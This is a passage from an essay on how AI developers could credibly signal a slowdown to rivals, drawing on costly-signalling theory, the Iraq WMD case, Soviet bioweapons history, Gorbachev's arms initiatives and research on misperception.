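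The gap between the models companies build and those they release may grow. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarizes an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models were better than anything on sale at mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies, though neither had announced such a policy. A company that adopted one would release models more slowly but might continue its own research at full speed, and it could truthfully call this a safety measure.

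The number of people who talked to Axios suggests that an American company would struggle to keep a major model secret for long. A rival could reasonably put the chance of detecting such a model well above 20%, though a leak about the model's existence may include little about how the company is using it.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a rule that would narrow the gap. Amodei had suggested that companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Rivals could then test any model being used to help build its successor, provided someone could check that companies were obeying the rule.

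### A Chinese advantage that benchmarks miss

Some Americans suspect that China is ahead in a way tests don't show. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard that the United States should widen its lead so that it could slow down. When Qian asked how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' general ability, consistently puts Chinese models behind American ones, but people still worry that benchmarks miss something, or that China has a secret advantage that will soon speed up its progress.

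Qian calls these worries the "but China" bundle and traces them partly to the shock of DeepSeek's success. In Qian's view, people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. For example, people argue that China's surveillance system and control of the internet give its developers more training data. But pretraining draws mostly on the public internet, where only about 1.1% of content is in Chinese. Outside crawlers can't access content on big Chinese platforms such as WeChat, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other.

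China is open about its power stations and its plans for AI, so most of this is not a suspicion of concealment. The idea that China has a secret advantage comes closer to one, and it has some basis, because outsiders can run benchmarks only on models they can get. A Chinese company may well have a better model in-house than those it has released. But American companies do too, so the ranking would reverse only if the hidden Chinese models were better than the hidden American ones, and China's shortage of chips makes that unlikely.

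Qian argues that the worry is more psychological than technical. That may be right, but an anxious official can still be correct, so each supposed advantage still needs checking.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction under inspection and kept sanctions in place. *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, explains that the regime secretly destroyed the weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programs shortly afterwards. In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, believing that the country still had the weapons.

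By destroying the weapons in secret, Iraq lost the best proof that they were gone. Inspectors can count missiles and watch workers cut them up, but they couldn't do this with weapons that Iraq said it had already blown up and buried. Iraq's records were too incomplete to confirm how many it had destroyed.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why Iraq's leaders didn't tell the whole truth about their old programs. Both further revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that the sanctions would end, so the leaders had little to gain from either, and officials disagreed about what to admit.

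The Iraqi government also had a principal-agent problem, in which subordinates don't reliably do what their leader wants. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, yet officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide. An outsider who assumed they were following his orders would naturally have concluded that Saddam was still lying.

Even real attempts to comply could look like deception. In 2002, American intelligence intercepted two Iraqi Republican Guard commanders discussing the removal of the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. An army hiding its nerve agents might have sent much the same message, but Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi records, concluded in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the regime had been trying to make sure it complied.

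James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, told Defense Media Network that American analysts believed Iraq must have weapons, because no rational actor would accept such political damage without something to hide. Their argument was reasonable, but it overlooked other motives. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogator that he had worried about looking weak to Iran.

The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official inquiries into the intelligence failure on Iraq in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He argued that the analysts should have been much less certain, but that better analysis of the same evidence would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. He also pointed out that deception is fairly easy, and that knowing this makes accurate information less valuable. Iraq's denials were true by 2003, but it had lied so often that they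 were very weak evidence.

The Bush administration made matters worse. Pfiffner writes in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* that it claimed more certainty than the ambiguous evidence supported and paid too little attention to alternative explanations.

Debs and Monteiro disagree that misperception caused the Iraq War. In their theory, a government that can't tell whether an enemy is arming may rationally attack if the weapons would shift the balance of power enough. Whether or not the theory explains Iraq, it identifies a limit of the detection calculation. A government may accept that the chance of a hidden program is only 9% and still think that too high. Likewise, even a small chance that a rival is cheating might lead an AI developer to refuse to slow down.

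Given Iraq's experience, a developer that wants credit for stopping should let witnesses in before it stops and keep its records. If it deletes the data from an abandoned training run, it may later be unable to prove that it abandoned the run.

### What Moscow believed about the American program

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. The government destroyed its stockpiles in front of American and foreign journalists and converted the facilities. At the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program. A few months later it signed the treaty banning such weapons.

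Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had all had to attend KGB briefings, where officials said that Washington had closed its military laboratories but was continuing the American program at universities and private companies. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former weapons facilities that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories. Its leader, the health minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial.

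He had a point, because one tour could reveal very little about laboratories elsewhere. But the Soviet leadership had already approved the expansion, so a better tour could hardly have changed it. In two decades, Soviet intelligence never located the American program that the Soviets were supposedly competing with.

It is unclear how many people in Moscow believed the story. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known that the Americans had stopped, but may not have passed this on. Others had reasons to encourage the suspicion. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet program, wanted to expand it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology and had found it easier to get for weapons than for medicine.

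The United States also gave Moscow a false reason to be suspicious. The FBI and the Army had been giving the Soviets misleading information about American weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive program was continuing. Leitenberg writes that other agencies did not learn of this until early 1971 and that the messages stopped by the middle of that year. As later happened in Iraq, officials were undermining their own government's policy.

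Historians disagree about how much harm the messages did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that suggests the messages may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the messages influenced how much anthrax the Soviets made but not whether they had a program, which dated from 1928. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the messages, and the records from the time of the decision remain classified.

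### Suspicion that evidence can reduce

Some suspicions of concealment respond to evidence and others don't. Probability theory provides a test, because an observer's prior must equal the average of the probabilities the observer expects to hold after the search:

prior = P(find) × P(hidden, given a find) + P(nothing) × P(hidden, given nothing)

In the earlier example with a 20% chance of detection, the government had a 10% chance of finding secret training, which would have made it certain, and a 90% chance of finding nothing, which would have lowered its estimated probability of secret training to 44%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 50%, the same as its original estimate. If finding a hidden program would raise the probability, finding nothing must lower it, even if only slightly. A government that becomes more suspicious in both cases is making a mistake.

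Wirtz thinks that once analysts treated Iraq's apparent deception as proof of weapons, they stopped seriously considering contrary evidence, and nobody pointed out that they could no longer disconfirm the claim. Political scientists call a general form of this habit the inherent bad faith model.

AI companies can make suspicion of secret work easier to test by publishing training metrics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI has published its models' log-perplexity, where lower is better. The figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and recently to around 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. If OpenAI later said it had paused pretraining, a further fall in log-perplexity would contradict the claim,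 while no change would be consistent with it.

But OpenAI measures perplexity on its own code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test, and the measure may miss improvements from post-training. A deceptive company could also leave out its best model. METR was able to search more effectively with access to Anthropic's internal data, which revealed three unreleased models, but that access covered only one company for a limited period.

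A rival may reasonably give OpenAI's figures little weight, but it can't treat their publication as a sign of deception if it would have treated silence the same way. It can avoid this mistake by deciding in advance what would count against its suspicion. An American official who believes in a secret Chinese advantage could write down what that advantage should produce, such as a Chinese model that overtakes the best American one within a year, and how much less likely the advantage would seem if none appeared.

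## When the cost of slowing makes restraint credible

A developer that wants its rival to believe in its restraint can send a costly signal instead of waiting for the rival to investigate. A costly signal is an action that a developer with other motives would find too expensive to copy. Its credibility depends on how the cost compares with what each kind of developer stands to gain.

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 with an example about job applicants. An employer can't tell productive applicants, who are worth 2 to the firm, from less productive ones, who are worth 1, but it can see how much education each has. A unit of education costs a less productive person 1 and a productive person only half as much, because studying comes more easily to her. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises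 an applicant's pay by 1. That much education would cost a less productive person 1.5, so she doesn't get it, but it costs a productive person only 0.75, so she does. The employer can therefore identify the productive applicants by their education, even if it taught them nothing.

If the employer lowered the bar to 0.8 units, everyone would study and the employer couldn't tell the two kinds of applicant apart. Economists say that the applicants "separate" at a bar of 1.5, because the two kinds behave differently, and "pool" at 0.8, because they behave alike.

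Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on an understanding between the two sides, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest actor. An index is something that observers believe is tied to an actor's real capabilities or intentions, and is therefore hard to fake. By these definitions, a press release about a pause is a signal and a fall in a data center's electricity use is an index. Jervis warned that actors manipulate indices too, once they know which ones their rivals are watching. For example, a company could shut down the data center that observers are monitoring and train its model at another.

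### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to slow down in the hope that its rival will do the same. An able developer, which has the chips and a working method, loses 10 by slowing down. A constrained developer loses only 1, because it couldn't have done much in that time anyway. An opportunist values the rival's slowdown at 4, because it will fall less far behind. A safety-minded developer values it at 12, because it gets the same benefit and also cares about the danger both developers face. Assume for now that the rival always reciprocates.

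| Developer | Value of the rival's slowdown | Cost of the delay | Net gain | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able opportunist | 4 | 10 | −6 | Continues |
| Able and safety-minded | 12 | 10 | +2 | Slows |
| Constrained opportunist | 4 | 1 | +3 | Slows |
| Constrained and safety-minded | 12 | 1 | +11 | Slows |

The slowdown alone therefore doesn't show whether a developer chose to hold back or had little choice. If the four kinds are equally common, a slowdown raises the probability that a developer is safety-minded from 50% to 67% and lowers the probability that it is able from 50% to 33%, so a rival that takes the slowdown as a sign of weakness will be right two times out of three.

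Proof that a developer had spare capacity rules out both constrained developers. The able opportunist would have continued, so only the able, safety-minded developer is left.

But the proof works only because the able opportunist would lose more from the delay than it would gain from the rival's slowdown. If the opportunist values that slowdown at 11 instead of 4, perhaps because it is about to lose its lead, it gains a net 1 by slowing, so all four developers slow. Proof of spare capacity then shows that the developer chose to slow down, but not whether it is the able opportunist or the able, safety-minded developer. The probability that it is safety-minded is 50%, the same as at the start.

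A longer delay that cost 11.5 would deter the opportunist and still leave the safety-minded developer with a gain of 0.5, but nobody knows these values precisely enough to aim for such a narrow range.

The rival's doubts also matter. With the original numbers, if the rival reciprocates only half the time, the able, safety-minded developer expects to gain 6 from slowing and lose 10, so it continues. The constrained opportunist still slows, because it expects to gain 2 and lose 1. The rival's suspicion that developers slow only when constrained then becomes accurate, because the able developer would have slowed if it had expected the rival to reciprocate. The able, safety-minded developer will slow only if it thinks the chance of reciprocation is at least 10/12, or about 83%. A real developer might slow at a lower chance, since it can also benefit from slowing alone, for instance by avoiding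 an accident with its own model.

### Four ways to pay

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon divided costly signals into two kinds. A government that sinks costs incurs them at once, whatever it does later, while one that ties its hands incurs them only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these definitions combine two separate questions, which are when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Each question has two possible answers, so there are four types of signal. Quek called the two additional types installment costs and reducible costs.

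| Type | When the developer pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in an AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | It scraps a half-finished training run |
| Installment costs | Later | No | It commits to paying for outside monitoring of its chips |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | It signs a contract with a penalty for resuming early |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | It deposits money and gets it back if it keeps the pause |

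CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* applies the four types to AI. Its examples include test facilities (sunk), tools that account for chip use in data centers (installment), public promises to evaluate models (tied hands), and investment in interpretable models (reducible).

Scrapping a training run gets attention, but the developer loses the money whether or not it keeps pausing, so the loss gives it no reason to continue. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies a more serious problem, though it concerns restraint in using AI rather than in building it. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive country has more to gain from winning its adversaries' trust than a peaceful one does, because it plans to exploit that trust later, so it will accept any sunk cost that a peaceful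 country would. Its counterpart in the payoff example is an opportunist that values the rival's slowdown at 13. Any delay costly enough to deter the opportunist would deter the safety-minded developer first.

Their argument depends on the prize being so large that no one could punish the winner. That may be true for a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power. A company that hopes to gain six weeks on a competitor could still be punished, so its rival can still learn something from a sunk cost.

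Installment costs, which are spread over time, have the same defect in Patell and Guest's analysis, and Quek adds that the sender may stop paying them. OpenAI's monitoring of its own training is one such cost, and the company could reduce it next month without telling anyone. A contract or an outside inspector would make that harder, but then the developer is also tying its hands.

Holding back the first version of Claude also cost Anthropic money over time. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei as saying that in 2022 the company feared a release would start an arms race. It waited until another company had released a chatbot, and Amodei says it lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. The loss was probably large, but in 2022 nobody had seen how popular ChatGPT would become, so Anthropic didn't know how much it was giving up. A rival should judge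 a developer's intentions by the cost the developer expected when it decided, which in this case may have been much smaller than the actual cost.

Tying hands seems to be the best option for an honest developer, which never incurs the penalty for breaking its word. It works well for threats, because voters tend to punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, doubts that it works as well for promises of restraint, since the public rarely objects when a leader turns out to be tougher on an adversary than promised. The experimental evidence is mixed. Yoder cites studies in which leaders faced a smaller political penalty for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or no penalty at all, while Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that found such penalties could make assurances credible.

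AI companies have a similar problem, because their investors and most of their customers want better models. In February 2026, Anthropic softened its promise to pause and suffered no obvious loss of business. A company that wants to bind itself to a pause therefore needs something stronger than its reputation, such as a contract whose penalty exceeds whatever it could gain by resuming early.

In Quek's experiments, participants found a sender who paid a small sunk, installment or tied-hands cost no more credible than one who paid nothing. Only high costs of these kinds made a difference, whereas even a small reducible cost helped. If rivals react the same way, a pause of a week or two may not make a developer more credible, but a modest deposit that it would lose by resuming might.

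Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of chips as a deposit in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. Patell and Guest point out that nobody knows how large the deposit should be, since powerful AI might make today's fortunes look trivial. They add that a country strong enough to break its commitment might also be strong enough to take the chips back. Only the problem of size applies to a company, because it has no army to take the chips back with.

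Signals of restraint often hurt honest developers as well as opportunists, whatever form the harm takes. In Yoder's military examples, a country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbor becomes more vulnerable to the others. Likewise, Anthropic can't slow down relative to OpenAI alone, because Google and the Chinese developers also gain from its delay. Honest developers will therefore avoid the signals that hurt them most, leaving milder ones that an opportunist can copy.

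Yoder also warns that a costly act may reveal an actor's views on an issue other than the one its rival cares about. China's push to control the South China Sea could reflect national feeling about the islands, which matters little to the United States, or a plan to dominate trade routes, which matters a great deal. Similarly, Anthropic told investors that it delayed training to protect its model's weights from theft. Even if the delay was expensive, it is better evidence that Anthropic worries about theft than that it would accept a slower race.

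### The difficulty of proving spare capacity

A capable developer can prove its capability by opening its chip records, showing that a training run was ready to start, or demonstrating the model it is withholding. All three also show a rival how strong its competitor is. A rival that learns the developer could restart tomorrow with twice the rival's compute may accept that the pause is sincere and still decide that slowing down is too risky, since the developer could change its mind.

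Patell and Guest find the same difficulty in government. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, adversaries might feel reassured, or they might conclude that such weapons were close.

METR's report on Anthropic, published the same month the company announced its delay, came close to proving that Anthropic had spare capacity. It found that Anthropic faced no significant bottleneck, so inability is a poor explanation for the delay, although METR did not examine whether Anthropic could have started this particular run on the planned date. But the report also found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which would have given a competitor looking for evidence of restraint a reason to hurry.

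CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises governments and companies to consider how and through which channels they reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. One way to apply this is to let an auditor inspect the developer's records and publish only a yes or no on whether it had the free chips, power and working method to carry out the training it postponed. A "yes" would still tell a rival that the developer could have managed at least that run, but not how much more it could do, or how.

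Idle chips would be the auditor's best evidence of deliberate restraint. An opportunist would be reluctant to leave expensive chips off, and an outsider might notice the drop in a site's power use and cooling. But chips also sit idle when the network equipment is late or the power supply is unreliable. An auditor could rule out such causes by asking the developer to run the chips at full load for a day and then switch them off again.

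Redirecting chips, as OpenAI did when it moved them from Astra to other models, is much less convincing because the developer loses less by delaying. If other work recovers 7 of the 10 that an able developer would have lost, it loses only 3, and an opportunist that values the rival's slowdown at 4 will slow down too. The same objection applies to Anthropic's delay, since its smaller-scale research continued.

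Redirecting chips can also hide work that never stopped. During much of a reinforcement-learning run, chips do nearly the same computation as when they answer customers' questions, so power readings would not easily distinguish the two. A company could also truthfully say it had paused training its flagship model while it tested the flagship's new methods on a smaller one or had an existing model write practice problems for the next. To check whether work on the next model had slowed, an auditor would need records of the jobs the chips ran and someone who understood what each job was for.

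Even complete records cover only the chips the auditor knows about. Patell and Guest note that an adversary would also want to rule out secret data centers, which might mean tracking a large share of the compute in the United States.

### Building trust in small steps

If one large gesture is too risky, two sides can begin with a smaller one. Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy actors can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's model as a two-round game. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect.

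| What happens | Benign player's score | Hostile player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

First-round scores are multiplied by a factor α, while second-round scores count in full. Let t be the probability that the other player is benign. In a single round, a benign player risks cooperating only if t is above one-half.

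With two rounds, cooperation can begin at lower levels of trust. Suppose that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, so that each player knows the other's type by the second. A hostile player that pretended to be benign would lose α in the first round, whichever type it met, and gain 2 in the second if the other player was benign. Its average gain in the second round would be 2t, so pretending isn't worthwhile if α is greater than 2t.

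A benign player that cooperates in the first round gains α if it meets another benign player and loses α if it meets a hostile one. When t is below one-half, this is an average loss of α(1 − 2t). In return, it expects to gain 2t in the second round. The first round therefore separates the two types when:

2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

If t is one-third, α has to be between 0.67 and 2. If t is only one-tenth, it has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. The range becomes very narrow when distrust is deep, but it never disappears, which is why Kydd concluded that benign states can always reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. Two AI developers who deeply distrusted each other would have to start with a small joint step, such as a short pause in one kind of training, and choose its size carefully. An opportunist would join a pause that was too short and wait for something better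 to exploit, while neither side would risk one that was too long.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each. For each game, the software paired the players at random, told them their own types, and gave them a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance that the other player was benign. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. After the first round, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

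As the theory predicts, cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves in the first round at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Second-round cooperation between two benign players was most common when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But they cooperated much less often than the model predicted. It predicted that two benign players would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over the levels of trust, the actual rate peaked at just over 40%. With a two-thirds chance that the other player was benign, it peaked at 54%. With a one-third chance, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

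Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. Benign players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating would have been rational. In one high-trust condition, players who cooperated in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, while those who defected earned 65. Those who defected also guessed the other player's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

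Students playing for small sums may be poor stand-ins for chief executives or ministers, who have more experience and more at stake. But the students had an easier problem in one respect, because they knew the odds and the stakes, and they knew that every move they saw was deliberate. A rival that sees an AI developer slow down can't be sure that the slowdown was deliberate.

### Lifting the constraint

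A constrained developer would have slowed down anyway, so its slowdown is weak evidence of its intentions. Brandon Yoder has studied the same problem in rising powers, which often cooperate with stronger states whatever their long-term aims. They are not yet strong enough for a confrontation, and cooperation discourages the stronger state from obstructing their growth. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, whose good behavior was consistent both with peaceful intentions and with waiting until it was stronger.

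The stronger state can learn more about a rising state's intentions by giving it greater freedom. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, models a declining power that withdraws from a region. Withdrawal makes a hostile rising state more likely to try to take control there, so continued cooperation becomes better evidence that the rising state is benign. Withdrawal is most useful early, when the declining power is still strong.

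For a developer short of chips, the equivalent is a delivery of chips. In the payoff example, enough chips would raise the constrained opportunist's cost of delay from 1 to 10, and it would resume work because the rival's slowdown is worth only 4. The safety-minded developer would keep waiting. Washington could use the same method to find out whether Chinese companies prefer cheap applications to the most advanced models. If they don't, Washington would have given a determined competitor the chips it lacked. A small shipment would be safer, but it might not change anyone's behavior, in which case it would reveal nothing.

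*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a more cautious approach, in which the declining power adopts limited containment, short of war. This reduces the reward for pretending to be friendly, which makes friendly behavior more credible. In the case where the signal failed, the opportunist valued the rival's slowdown at 11. If the rival slows down slightly less, so that its slowdown is worth 1.5 less to either kind of developer, the opportunist's value falls to 9.5. That is less than the 10 it would lose by delaying, so it won't delay. The safety-minded developer's value falls to 10.5, so it still will. By slowing down slightly less, the rival can therefore tell the two apart. But if it reduces the value of its slowdown by more than 2, the safety-minded developer won't delay either.

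The historical evidence for both methods is suggestive. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder's 2013 dissertation, examined four cases, including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere around 1900, after which its relations with the United States improved. The cases largely supported the theory, but most of the leaders were unaware that their policies could reveal anything about the other side's intentions.

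### Gorbachev's offers

Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and tried several ways to reassure the United States. Some required greater sacrifices than others, which makes them a useful test of the theory.

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer, arguing that the Soviets had just completed a round of tests, that the United States needed to test new weapons, and that it couldn't reliably verify a ban. The United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

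Nobody in Washington doubted that the Soviet Union could test, and it confirmed this by testing more than twenty times in 1987. The doubts were about how much it gave up by pausing and why it paused. A country that has just finished a series of tests gives up little by waiting a few months, and any Soviet leader would have valued an American halt because it would have slowed American weapons development. The moratorium therefore resembled the case in which the opportunist values the rival's slowdown at 11.

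That argument was reasonable in August 1985 but became weaker as the moratorium continued. After a year, a series of tests completed shortly before the moratorium no longer explained much, yet the American position had hardly changed. The refusal is also an imperfect measure of what the administration believed, because it wanted to test for its own reasons and might have refused even if it had been certain that Gorbachev was sincere.

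The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, was much harder to dismiss. It required both countries to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They had eliminated 2,692 by the end of the three-year elimination period (Brookings 2016). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of these, more than twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors watch. Yoder argues that an arms agreement is a credible signal only if it favors the other side, because a hostile state would also sign one that favored itself. By that standard the treaty was a good signal.

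A year later, at the United Nations, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

American opinion shifted only partly. In Moscow in 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. In January 1989, after the announcement of the troop cuts, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much the two sides trusted each other. The book chapter *The End of the Cold War* examines this question for the years 1985 to 1990.

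Skeptics had a good argument that economic weakness explained the Soviet military cuts. Growth had slowed, the armed forces consumed a large share of output, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 reduced export earnings. A government short of money would shrink its army whatever its intentions, so the cuts were weaker evidence of restraint, as a slowdown is when an AI developer is short of chips. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space to rebuild the economy and compete more effectively later.

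Economic weakness explains some of the initiatives better than others. The INF Treaty saved relatively little, because the Soviet Union had already built the missiles and most of its military spending went elsewhere. The troop cuts promised much larger savings, so a shortage of money explains them better. But a government that only wanted to save money could have disbanded units deep inside its own territory. Gorbachev's plan also withdrew from Eastern Europe the assault-landing and river-crossing units that an army would need for a surprise attack on the West. The choice of units is better evidence of his intentions than the number of soldiers.

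The INF Treaty also reassured NATO in a way that didn't depend on Gorbachev's motives, since even a hostile government can't fire missiles it has destroyed. A pause in AI training offers no such protection, because the developer still has its chips, its methods and its existing models. To match the treaty, the developer would have to destroy some of its chips or put them under someone else's control.

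The strongest evidence came in the autumn of 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe while several hundred thousand Soviet troops were still stationed there. The Soviet Union had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 it was short of money but still had enough tanks to intervene, and Gorbachev decided not to use them. Weakness explains that decision less well than it explains the troop cuts, although an invasion would also have lost him the Western trade and credit that his economy badly needed.

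## Why observers tend to read slowing as weakness

A costly signal reassures a rival only if the rival interprets the sacrifice as the sender intended. Skeptics in Washington attributed Gorbachev's troop cuts to a failing economy, and they had a reasonable case. But observers attribute an adversary's welcome acts to weakness often enough that psychologists and political scientists have looked for part of the explanation in the observers themselves. They have described several mechanisms, not all of which lead to the same predictions about how a rival will treat an AI slowdown.

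### Seeing what one expects

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. He drew on an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who asked people to identify playing cards, a few of which had the wrong color, such as a red spade. People took longer to identify these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. After identifying one correctly, they recognized others much faster.

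A delayed AI model is very ambiguous evidence of what caused the delay. Jervis gives the example of looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball nearby, a baseball farther off and a basketball farther still can all cast the same image on the retina, so a person who guesses wrong hasn't distorted the evidence. Similarly, a chip shortage, a failed training run and a decision to wait can all leave the same gap between releases. A rival who believes AI companies always go as fast as they can will conclude that a company that slowed had no choice.

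Observers' experience affects which explanation occurs to them. In a study that Jervis cites, executives from sales, accounting and production read the same data about a company and recommended what would be best for the whole company. Their answers heavily reflected their departments. An AI executive who spends her week bargaining for chips can easily imagine a competitor running short of them, but she may never have seen a competitor give up a lead on purpose.

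An observer has probably heard of companies holding back for safety, but she may not believe that any really do. Jervis thought this kind of disbelief was harder to correct than a mistake about a single case, such as the one British leaders made in the 1930s, when they knew there could be another Napoleon but didn't think Hitler was one. If people learn to recognize restraint the way subjects in a card experiment learned to recognize red spades, one undeniable example could make them much quicker to recognize the next.

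Jervis also expected people to dismiss contrary evidence more easily when it arrives in pieces than all at once. OpenAI disclosed its summer pause, the restart of its largest run and its chip figures on three different days, so a suspicious rival could have found a separate excuse for ignoring each. This complicates Kydd's advice that distrustful parties begin with small steps, because steps small enough to be safe are also easy to ignore. A developer could avoid this by taking several small steps and then publishing the evidence for all of them together.

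None of this has to be irrational. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, assumed he had made a mistake, and so missed the chance to discover Neptune. But an astronomer who changed his theory after every odd reading would make no progress. In Jervis's view, Churchill was no more open-minded about Nazi Germany than Chamberlain. Both men fitted each German action to what they already believed, and Churchill's belief happened to be right. Jervis did think decision-makers more often hold on to a theory too long than abandon it too soon.

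### Circumstance and character

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued that people's desires shape how they explain another side's behavior. They attribute behavior they dislike to its character and behavior they like to its circumstances. They see an adversary that stands firm in a crisis as stubborn by nature, but assume that one that backs down had no choice. Mercer tested the idea on a series of European crises before the First World War.

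On this account, a rival would say that a developer sped up because it is reckless and slowed down because it was short of chips, so the rival would not expect the slowdown to last. The rival would lose trust in the developer with each acceleration and regain little from a slowdown.

Jervis thinks that when people's expectations and desires conflict, their expectations usually have more influence on how they interpret evidence. He wrote that Americans in the 1960s would have liked to believe that the Soviet Union had given up trying to dominate the world, but they read ambiguous evidence as showing the opposite because they expected it to.

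When a long-standing adversary slows down, both accounts predict the same reaction, because the slowdown is both unexpected and welcome. They differ about a company with a reputation for caution. If expectations matter most, observers will readily believe that the company slowed for safety. If desires matter most, a competitor who is glad of the delay will still look for a shortage, while customers who wanted the new model will attribute the delay to timidity.

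Mercer's mechanism points to outside circumstances in general, which could include a court order or investor pressure. Observers of AI probably settle on weakness because nearly every developer is short of chips, so a shortage is an easy explanation to find.

### Devaluing an adversary's offer

The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger studied reactive devaluation, in which people value a proposal less because an adversary made it. In the 1980s, researchers surveyed pedestrians in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep American and Soviet cuts in nuclear weapons. When told that Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it was even-handed or favored the United States. The figure was 80% for those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% for those told it came from Gorbachev.

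Some of this difference may be sensible. A pedestrian who knows little about missiles can reasonably suspect that a Soviet plan contains something good for the Soviets. Such a reaction is harder to defend when someone asks for a particular concession, gets it, and then decides it was never worth much.

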